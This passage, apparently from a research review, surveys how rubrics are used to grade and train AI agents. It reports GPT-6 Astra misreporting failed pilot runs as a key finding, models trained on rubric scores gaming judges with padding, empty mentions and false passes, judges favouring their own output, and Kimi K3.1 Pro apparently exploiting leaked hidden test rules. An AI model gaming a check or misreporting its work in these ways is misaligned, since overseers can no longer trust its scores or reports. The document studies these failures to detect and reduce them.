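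A separate experiment used all three models' attempts to repair the first drafts of the rubrics. This changed 29 rubrics, including 20 that the single-attempt check had accepted. The changed rubrics covered 48.6% of the benchmark's required fixes, up from 38.5% before the repairs. Model reviewers examined 19 of the 20 extra repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, four harmful and four neutral. They also found errors in the reference workbooks for 11 of the 19 tasks. If attempts by several unrelated models conflict with a rubric, the answer it was based on may be wrong.

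The repaired rubrics were also more lenient, passing 61% of Astra's nominally wrong workbooks on these tasks, compared with 11% before. Some of these passes corrected a faulty reference, but others were mistakes, such as accepting an error that all three models had made. Hasanbeig and colleagues also tested the repairs on the same workbooks that had prompted them. Comparing attempts uncovered real defects, but an expert still needs to decide which side is right.

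The plain rubrics were almost five times as long as RubricCraft's and covered more of the required fixes, 57% against 46%. But with this wider coverage, they also contradicted 14.0% of the benchmark's detailed requirements, compared with 2.6% for RubricCraft. Some contradictions may reflect errors in the references. When a criterion does require the wrong value, it is worse than a missing one, because it takes points away from correct work.

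### Criteria from people's corrections

People often realize what they want only when they see work that lacks it. EvalGen, a study cited by Hasanbeig and colleagues, found that users need criteria to grade outputs but change those criteria as they grade.

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, turned this process into a way of writing rubrics. Thirty people worked with agents on a total of 600 writing and visual design tasks. A language model drafted the first criteria and marked the agent's work. The user could overrule the marks, rewrite the criteria, send comments, change the agent's plan or edit the file directly, for example by dragging part of a figure. The model then wrote new criteria based on these actions, and the cycle continued until the user was satisfied.

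The resulting rubrics caught 16.0% to 22.3% more failures in imperfect work than rubrics from models or people alone. Direct editing may help because a user can fix a fault without describing it. But criteria based on corrections will fit the drafts that prompted them, so, as with the banking rubrics, they could miss mistakes made by an agent with different weaknesses.

The corrections also mix professional standards with personal taste. Wang and colleagues separate criteria that users share from those specific to one person, and their adapted agents improved on both kinds. One user's preference for bold figure titles is a good criterion for a personal assistant, but a benchmark that included it would penalize equally good work, so someone has to sort the criteria before reusing them.

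### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, judges agents by the standard it expects of its staff. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) uses a rubric of the items on which Epoch would evaluate an employee. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Epoch would have rejected any of their work, or asked for revisions, if an employee had submitted it.

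Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met mainly the easier items, so a score of 65% does not mean they are 65% of the way to automating the job. For instance, models proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

An AI agent's work can look complete and still be useless. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. This work would get full marks under a rubric that required only a pilot experiment, a table of results and a key finding.

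Other objections concerned judgement and style. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics but crammed too much information into its chart, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one. Fable 5.1 made acceptable basic charts on most first attempts, however, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates the work. Dropping mastered tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average score then understates how much of Epoch's work models can do.

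In November, Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two roughly tie at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But when Epoch graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six met the employee standard on any task. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

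The 17-point gap suggests that practical work can differ considerably even when benchmark results are similar. But the test is small. With 11 equally weighted tasks, as in October, 17 points is less than two tasks' worth of credit, so a few unusual results could produce much of the gap. The test also reflects a single organization's standard, and another employer might care less about a cluttered chart.

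### Acceptance without a rubric

Reviewers can also decide whether to accept work without a rubric. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses a panel of 40 judges to assess whether a reasonable client would accept agents' work on real freelance projects. Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, reports that the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Much stronger agents have since appeared, so the number is mainly of historical interest.

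A rubric score and an acceptance rate can differ greatly for the same kind of work, because a reviewer can reject a deliverable for a single serious fault. In the banking benchmark, the best model met just over half the criteria, but the bankers found no file they would send on unedited.

Acceptance is usually the more useful measure for a client. But it is worse than partial credit for tracking weak agents, and developers learn little from it about what to fix unless reviewers explain their decisions.

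### The weaknesses of whole-work review

The GDPval and METR studies found that experts who judge the whole work often disagree with one another, so a single expert's verdict is a poor standard for deciding whether a rubric is wrong.

Adding reviewers can make comparisons more reliable. If one of two deliverables is always truly better and experts make independent mistakes at the same rate, GDPval's 71% agreement implies that each expert picks the better one about 82% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 92% of the time. Real comparisons don't fully fit these assumptions, because GDPval's graders could also rate two deliverables as equally good, as Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes, and some disagreements reflect different preferences.

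A majority vote does not remove biases that the reviewers share. If a neat layout makes all three experts more trusting, they may approve the same faulty workbook. An expert in a hurry could also easily miss the pasted totals in RubricCraft's example. A criterion such as "the totals are formulas" would make every reviewer check them.

This gets worse over time, because a reviewer with several long comparisons to do will probably get tired and check less. A rubric reduces the effort by directing reviewers to particular parts of the work. It also lets someone else repeat the check and see where two reviewers differ.

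Replacing the experts with a language model saves time but introduces other biases. Hasanbeig and colleagues cite evidence that models judging whole answers are inconsistent and influenced by the answers' order and length. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Rubrics do not eliminate favouritism, as the tests of self-preference showed, but they allow people to inspect the individual marks.

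The two methods have different weaknesses, so each can expose problems in the other. The city could ask several planners to accept or reject each report in a sample of bus reports, without seeing the rubric or the scores, and to explain their decisions. If a report scored 90% but the planners reject it because of the depot claim, the rubric needs a criterion on charging capacity. If they accept a report that scored 50%, some criteria may be unfair or too heavily weighted. If they disagree with one another, the city has to decide what it wants from the report before anyone can write a suitable criterion.

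## What happens when a model is trained on rubric scores

Training tests a rubric harder than auditors and reviewers do. They examine the work that agents happen to produce, whereas a model in training gradually learns whatever raises the score, including tricks such as mentioning winter range without discussing it. A training run therefore shows which ways of raising the score exist, provided that a separate assessment checks the work.

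### A weak judge and a strong judge

For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a judge model scored them against the rubric to set the reward. In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with otherwise identical settings.

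A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded answers from successive stages of training. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had marked as failed at the previous check and now marked as passed. They then calculated the share by weight of these newly passed criteria that all three panel models rejected.

| Training run | Newly won criteria that the whole panel rejects |
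|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 39% at first, 65% at the end |
| Science, weak judge | 63% at first, 75% at the end |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21% throughout |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the credit the model was learning to earn came from false passes. The true shares of false passes are probably higher than measured, because a criterion counts as rejected only if all three panel models reject it.

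Early training did improve the answers. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 25% to 38% by step 250, then slipped to 36% by step 450. The weak judge's score kept rising to the end, so developers watching only that number would have had no reason to stop training. The model's score on HealthBench, which the researchers used as an outside check, also rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and then fell to 27.7. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9 and stayed close to that.

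The problem also occurred in larger models. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel gave higher scores overall, but the share of new passes it rejected again rose by about 25 percentage points.

This difference would have been hard to predict from an ordinary agreement study. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, GPT-4o-mini had a macro F1 of about 75 and GPT-OSS-120B about 80. The two judges were only 5 points apart on these answers, which nobody had optimized, but their false passes differed sevenfold once a model trained against them. The panel members scored 79 to 81 on the same set, no better than the strong judge, so some of the marks they rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct.

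One way to avoid relying on a panel is to add known biases to a model judge and then train a model against it, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Because they know the biases, they can see when the model starts to exploit them.

### Three kinds of false pass

The four runs produced 53,447 false passes. Mahmoud and colleagues had one language model explain each mistake and another sort the explanations, which gave three groups of similar size. The table illustrates the groups using a real RubricHub criterion and invented answers. The criterion requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood.

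| Mistake | Share | An answer the judge might wrongly pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, but does not mention dilution |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | Says that mild anaemia is normal in pregnancy, without giving the reason |
| Accepts the right topic with the wrong claim | 29.4% | Says that red cell mass rises more than plasma volume |

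The strong judge made far fewer mistakes than the weak one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The model was apparently getting more of the false passes that the judges already tended to give.

Rubric writers can prevent much of the first kind by splitting compound criteria. Clearer instructions to the judge seem to help less, since the grading prompt already required every part of a criterion to be met. The third kind is the most worrying for a reader, because an answer can earn points for a fact while stating the opposite.

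### What a better judge does not fix

The strong judge was right most of the time, but training a model with it still made the answers worse in some respects. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the three panel models pairs of medical answers, one from the untrained model and one from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it reviewed each answer as a whole without the rubric.

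They also rated both answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The right-hand columns show a repeat of the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Before training | After | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
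| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The criteria explain much of this. Presence criteria carry about 90% of the weight in these rubrics, and the share that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share of absence criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a model can meet by adding the same sentence to every answer. The share met rose by only 12.5 points for criteria that require a specific fact.

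Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, versions that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of false claims hardly varied with the number of presence criteria met, so the trained model seems to have added errors mainly by saying more.

The instructions for the whole-work review may have exaggerated the reversal. The panel had to rate a long answer with several mistakes below a short accurate one, and score factual correctness by the number of mistakes, regardless of length. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, since a patient can act on any of the mistakes. But no doctors compared the two models, and a judge with other instructions might have found them closer.

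The milder result on HealthBench fits this explanation, because HealthBench gives absence criteria more weight. But the answers also grew less there, to 3,444 characters, so the types of criteria may not explain the whole difference.

A better judge still helped. GPT-5.4 rated overall quality in medicine 2.26 points lower after training with the weak judge and 0.95 points lower after training with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. Marking the same criteria more accurately can't fix the remaining drop if the rubric has no criterion for what went wrong.

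### Grouping the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. In the study, Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics and scored in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's question-specific criteria, which resemble the ones used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on HealthBench's general criteria, on which physicians agreed. These cover, for example, whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

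The researchers trained the model repeatedly on the same prompts, changing one thing at a time. Each result for a trained model is the average of three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points rule | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points rule, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Points rule, critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
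| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training with the points rule lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of those points, about a third, and coverage rose slightly. Shortening the answers recovered only 1.1 points.

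This is good evidence that length is not the whole cause, though the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Under the points rule, the trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one, and halving the limit made its answers 42% shorter. Comparison with the rewritten groups gives stronger evidence. That model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, clearly longer than the shortened ones, but scored almost 10 points higher on appropriateness, so the content the model added apparently mattered as well as the amount.

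One test question was "My baby has a fever." The model trained with the points rule replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried. The model trained with rewritten groups met both criteria in 5,300 characters. In another case, the points-rule model did not mention calling an ambulance until more than 2,000 characters into its reply.

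None of the rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. The scores for separate groups are added together, so adding more material still raises the reward. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model restored appropriateness, but only when it was strong enough to keep the model from learning much.

The effect also depends on the subject. With the points rule, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. Medical criteria often reward naming an item, while science criteria tend to require a derivation or a calculation, which is harder to fake. The researchers could not fully explain the increase for writing.

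In medicine, two model judges that weren't given a rubric also preferred the untrained model to the points-rule one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 66% of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided pairs, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 1%. Because model judges can disagree this much, a result from one needs support from a second model judge or from people.

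### Hiding part of the rubric during training

Another remedy, proposed by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Rubric Dropout*, keeps the criteria and the formula but hides a random part of each rubric at every training step. With 40% hidden, one step might leave out the winter-range and summary items in the bus rubric. The original report would then score 17 out of 17, and adding a token paragraph on winter range would earn nothing. A later step would usually hide different items. Within a step, all attempts at the same prompt are graded on the same subset, so their scores remain comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

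The idea is that a shortcut raises the score less reliably if the criterion it satisfies is repeatedly removed. Machine-written rubrics contain many criteria that can be met by such shortcuts. One RubricHub rubric about an elbow injury in small children requires each of two technical names for the injury to appear at least twice, which any model can learn to do without learning more about the injury.

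Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on questions from two other benchmarks, HealthBench Hard and ResearchQA, and both GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. In science, the score from Sonnet fell more than 21 points from its peak. By then, every science answer ran to the maximum length, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

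The table shows Sonnet's average score between steps 400 and 600, after the decline had set in.

| Model and subject | Nothing hidden | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

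The gains in science are fairly convincing because they appear at all three model sizes. The medical gains are small enough that they could be luck. Most results come from a single run. When the researchers ran the 4B medical model twice with half the rubric hidden, it scored 26.2 and 23.1, and the lower score is no better than with nothing hidden.

Dropout also slows the decline without preventing it. The 8B science model peaked at 67.5 with the full rubric, about 10 points above the later average with dropout. A developer who can afford occasional checks by a stronger judge would therefore do better to train with the full rubric and stop at the peak. The researchers used Sonnet only for checks because it costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Dropout is an alternative when no such judge is available, and it adds almost no expense.

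Too much dropout can make results worse. In a separate comparison on medical questions, hiding 60% of the criteria gave a score of 27.7, slightly worse than hiding none, probably because the remaining criteria were too few to represent a good answer. Giving more weight to criteria on which the model's attempts differed did worse still, at 27.0. This method may concentrate training on the criteria the model is learning to game.

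Hiding criteria at random is less effective when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, both are hidden in only a quarter of the steps. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and hid each group as a whole. This "block dropout" raised Sonnet's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

### Repairing the rubric before training

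Developers can also look for the shortcuts before a model finds them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use one language model in several roles to attack a rubric and repair it. As the attacker, the model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. As a quality judge, it checks that the flaw is real and that it makes the answer substantially worse. The model then revises the rubric so that the flawed answer loses points, and finally checks that the valid criteria are still intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

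In the simplest example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France requires only that the answer name Paris. An answer that also says Paris is in Asia gets full marks, so the repaired rubric checks the location too. Most repairs seem to make existing criteria more precise, since the average rubric on one test set grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 items.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question gave the better answer the higher score in 70.1% of cases, counting ties as half. After the attacks and repairs, this rose to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. The figure was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing out a flawed answer, and some of the resulting repairs may have penalized good answers.

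Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 real user questions. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, they raised Qwen2.5-3B's length-controlled win rate from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the next-best rubrics raised it to 22.8%. For Qwen3-4B, they beat the next-best rubrics by only 0.3 points. The advantage held after correction for length and formatting, which suggests that the models were not just writing longer answers. But these benchmarks measure the preferences of one model judge, GPT-4.1, and do not directly measure how much reward hacking the repairs prevented.

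The method can expose a flaw only if the model can both invent and recognize it. An attacker might well invent a bus report that exaggerates the depot's charging capacity. But the quality judge could not confirm the error without the city's records, so the rubric would not change.

### Research agents trained on long tasks

All the experiments above used models with at most 32 billion parameters, which wrote single answers without tools. Agents that work for many steps have more ways to raise a score. They can search for longer, cite more sources or copy text they find.

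In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. They expected a fixed rubric to miss evidence and invite reward hacking, so they changed the rubrics during training. GPT-4.1 first searched for material on each question and wrote permanent criteria. At every training step, it then compared the agent's latest reports and added criteria that rewarded useful findings missing from the existing rubric or penalized bad habits.

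The penalties are needed to discourage faults such as copying. Part of the reward is for citations that support the text, and a sentence copied word for word from a source is always fully supported. Once several reports do this, GPT-4.1 can add a criterion against it. The rubric can therefore cover faults that nobody predicted, but only after they appear and GPT-4.1 detects them.

The agent had first learned from 16,000 examples, most of which record how GPT-5 handled research tasks and shorter questions. The table compares the agent's scores before and after the rubric training.

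| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA (scientific literature) | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearchBench | 39.0 | 45.4 |

These gains are large and carry over to rubrics that the agent did not train on, but all four benchmarks are also scored with rubrics. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the HealthBench score also rose, by about 10 points with the strong judge, while a whole-work review found the answers slightly worse overall. The research agent's gains may come from better research, better coverage of the kind of things rubrics list, or both. Expert comparisons of reports from before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

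To keep the changing part of the rubric short, Shao and colleagues drop criteria on which all attempts get the same mark and keep those with the most variation. This saves effort because the algorithm learns nothing from a criterion that every attempt meets. But it could also remove a penalty as soon as the agent stops committing the fault, and the fault may then return until GPT-4.1 spots it again. Variation-based weighting also did poorly in the dropout study, which is another reason for caution, although that method did not write any new criteria.

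Shan and Shao warn that the criteria may drift from their original purpose when the rubric and the model change together. *MetaRubric* (2026) tries to limit this drift by revising criteria in response to the model's errors while keeping the initial rubric's requirements.

### Picking the best of many attempts

Selecting reports by rubric score can have a similar effect without any training. Suppose an agent writes 16 bus reports and a program submits the one with the highest score. If one report in ten earns the winter-range points with an empty phrase, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the 16 does so (1 − 0.9¹⁶). The program will favour that report over an otherwise equal one without the phrase. The city therefore receives such reports far more often, even though the agent has not changed.

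Random grading errors also inflate scores when the highest-scoring answer is selected. If a judge gets 10% of marks wrong at random, the highest-scoring of 16 equally good answers will be roughly 16 points above the average with an 11-item rubric, and 5 points above it with a 100-item rubric. The inflation is smaller when a developer tests many versions of an agent on a benchmark and publishes the best result. Over 100 tasks with 100 criteria each, luck adds only about half a point, but a version that exploits a systematic weakness of the judge can gain much more.

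*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied this kind of pressure with judges that had neither a rubric nor the correct answer. A small model solved school maths problems, judged its own solutions and trained on the verdicts. The share of solutions it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou found the same pattern without training when a judge selected among several attempts at programming and competition maths problems.

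The accuracy was so low because Zhou had the model answer without working through the problem. When the model could reason first, it got most answers right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only about 9 to 13 points. A judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers, so selection and training do the most damage on tasks that the model mostly fails.

Even a panel of three models from different families unanimously accepted 55% of the wrong answers after training, which suggests that panels like Mahmoud and colleagues' may also miss some errors. Making the judge solve the problem before using the proposed answer worked better, cutting its rate of accepting wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. A judge could calculate the ten-year cost in the bus report this way, but it is less clear what it should work out in advance for a criterion about the quality of an argument.

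A judge may also be good at grading in general but bad at choosing the best of several attempts. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) explains that a judge's scores can agree well with true quality across a benchmark because it separates easy tasks from hard ones. Choosing between attempts at a single task requires finer distinctions. In the paper's example, the best of four answers has a quality of 0.90, but the judge gives all four the top score, so the program picks one at random and gets an average quality of 0.74.

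*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents' work were less accurate when they had to pick a sound attempt out of a group with four to seven flawed ones than when they compared it with one flawed attempt at a time. Some of the drop is expected because picking from a group requires getting several comparisons right. A judge that is right in 90% of independent pairs would rank the sound attempt above all of five flawed ones only 59% of the time.

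Revising the work after each score has the same weakness. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a system repeatedly revised its transcription of a table, and a judge scored every version. On one of two datasets, the highest-scoring version was on average worse than the first attempt. On the other, accepting only revisions that scored at least 20 points higher brought a small improvement, but the researchers chose that margin after seeing the results.

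Anyone who selects work by its score should have a different judge, or preferably a person, grade the chosen version again, because the winning score is likely to be too high.

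## How well models can guess criteria they are not shown

The models that Mahmoud and colleagues trained never saw a rubric, yet they learned to meet more of its criteria. Starace and colleagues also hid PaperBench's rubrics, so working out what to replicate is part of the test. If an agent can find out or predict the criteria some other way, a high score is weaker evidence that it understands the task.

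### Ways to learn a hidden rubric

An agent can infer many criteria from the request itself. If a city asks for a ten-year cost, the rubric will include points for one, and an agent that supplies it is doing what the client wants. Other criteria can be inferred from the conventions of the genre. A medical answer will often earn points for advising when to seek care, and a business report for opening with a summary, so an agent can meet these criteria without understanding the case.

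Published rubrics may also end up in a model's training data. If an agent can submit its work repeatedly and see the score each time, it can work out the criteria one by one. Suppose it adds a summary page to the bus report and the score rises from 68% to 80%. The agent can then infer that the rubric rewards a summary and that this criterion is worth 12% of the positive points.

A bare pass or fail result reveals much less about hidden criteria. In *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build server software, agents could run a hidden check while they worked but could not see its tests. This feedback helped some failing attempts pass, but the benchmark remained far from solved. One agent submitted its work after failing the check nine times, although it had checks left.

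Some systems tell the agent what the criteria require. LangChain's *Grading rubrics* documents a beta tool that has an agent revise its work against a rubric. When the agent finishes, a grader model marks each criterion and explains what the work is missing for any that failed. The agent then tries again until every criterion passes or it reaches a limit, which is three rounds of grading by default. The grader reads only the transcript unless the developer gives it tools for opening files or running tests.

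This is a sensible way to get work done if the rubric describes what the client needs. But a separate grader should then measure the result, as with any work selected by its score, preferably using criteria the agent never received.

### What models predict from the request alone

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by models with criteria written by experts. The benchmark has 1,147 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. The experts wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept only the essential ones, usually four to six per request. The table shows how well five automatic methods reproduced the experts' lists.

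| Method | Criteria per request | Experts' criteria it found | Its criteria with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

Even the best method, which had help from general criteria written by people, missed nearly half of what the experts considered essential. The last column looks worse than it is. If the experts list five criteria and a model lists 15 distinct ones, about ten will have no match even when the model finds all five. Some unmatched criteria may also be reasonable ones that the reviewer thought inessential.

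The missed criteria often concern problems with the request. One user asked for Java code that converts database queries from one language to another and handles "all the cases", which is not realistic. The experts required the answer to say so, state which cases it covers and provide code for those. The model's list instead required particular software libraries that the user had never mentioned. A judge using that list accepted a partial converter that was presented as complete and rejected the answer that stated its limits.

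In another example, a user asked for the savings on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts' criteria required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed a rate of 3% scored higher than one that asked. An agent that guesses criteria this way will tend to give an answer that looks complete when it should ask a question.

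The omissions also affected which answer a judge preferred. GPT-5.1 picked the better answer in 54.6% of pairs with criteria it had written itself and in 82.9% with the experts' criteria. Across seven models, the gap was between 22 and 28 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs, such as ones where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers. The effect was largest on safety questions, where Gemini 3 Flash was right 25% of the time with its own criteria, well below chance, and 91% with the experts', which specify when a model should refuse.

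Generating more criteria didn't help. With GPT-4o-mini, going from four sampled rubrics to 32 lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%.

These results put a rough limit on how well the models of early 2026 could predict a rubric from a request, but agents may do better in practice. They can meet a criterion without predicting it by doing the work well, and they have more information than the request alone. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote criteria for choosing the best of 16 attempts to fix a software problem. When it could not look at the project's code, the success rate of the chosen attempts was 4.0 points lower for one agent model and 1.4 points lower for another.

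Training can also improve how well models predict criteria they are not shown. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric from the question alone by having it imitate a version of itself that is also given a reference answer.

### Answers with and without the list

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much seeing the criteria helps. Its 1,000 problems range from mathematics to law essays and have about ten criteria each. A model answered each problem and then had four chances to improve its answer. GPT-4.1 was the judge, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion.

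| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| After revising without the criteria | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| After revising with the full list | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| After revising with the failed criteria named | 94.7% | 69.7% |

The extra rounds were almost useless without the criteria. The models could fix many of their omissions but did not know which ones mattered. When Lee and colleagues revealed half of the criteria in another test, models fixed most of the faults they were told about but still struggled with the others, so seeing those criteria did not help them much to infer the rest.

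The all-or-nothing rule makes the benefit look larger. With ten independent criteria, raising the chance of meeting each one from 89% to 97% would raise the pass rate from 31% to 74%, about as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro gained from seeing the full list. The list may also have revealed parts of the solution, because the researchers derived most criteria from reference answers. Newer models may need less help, but the experiment shows that hiding a rubric can lower the pass rate substantially.

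### Writing as if the rubric were visible

A model that trains on rubric scores may need the list less and less. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* with what they call the *self-internalization gap*. They put the rubric into the model's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. Then they calculated how probable the same model finds those answers with the rubric in view and how probable it finds them when it sees only the prompt:

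gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The gap is normally negative, because a model is less likely to produce answers written for a rubric when it isn't shown that rubric. Suppose the model gives each token a typical probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it. The gap is ln(0.45) − ln(0.60), or about −0.29. If training raises the second probability to 0.57, the gap shrinks to about −0.05. A gap of zero would mean that the rubric makes no difference to how likely the model is to write these answers.

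In all four training runs, the gap correlated with the scores from the panel of stronger judges at between 0.91 and 0.97. When a strong judge set the reward, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training. With a weak judge, it stopped shrinking or widened again partway through, at about the time the panel's score peaked. Developers could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, without running a panel. Longer answers do not explain the pattern, since length grew most in the runs where the gap stopped closing.

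However, a smaller gap does not necessarily mean better answers, because the panel's scores and the gap both depend on the same rubrics. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap shrank until the end, even though the panel preferred the untrained model when it reviewed the work as a whole.

The learning was also far from complete. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed the untrained model the rubric, the panel gave the model 75% in medicine and 65% in science. No version trained with the weak judge scored that high in either field without the rubric. In medicine, the best of those versions improved only about a quarter as much as the untrained model did when shown the rubric.

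Other researchers train models for this ability directly. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), a teacher model sees the prompt and the rubric, while a student model sees only the prompt and learns to match the teacher's word choices. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses a similar method and reports better HealthBench results than training on rubric scores. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that training on rubric scores did better on its three benchmarks, and its students levelled off well below a teacher that could see the rubric. The studies used different models and tests, so it is unclear which method is better, but a model can learn to meet some criteria that it never sees at test time.

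### Leaked tests and familiar templates

A model that has memorized a benchmark does not need to infer its hidden criteria. The clearest recent evidence concerns hidden tests for coding agents, which play much the same role as hidden criteria. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes Schaeffer and Räuker's audit of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the auditors changed a task so that it contradicted such a rule, K3.1 Pro kept following the original rule.

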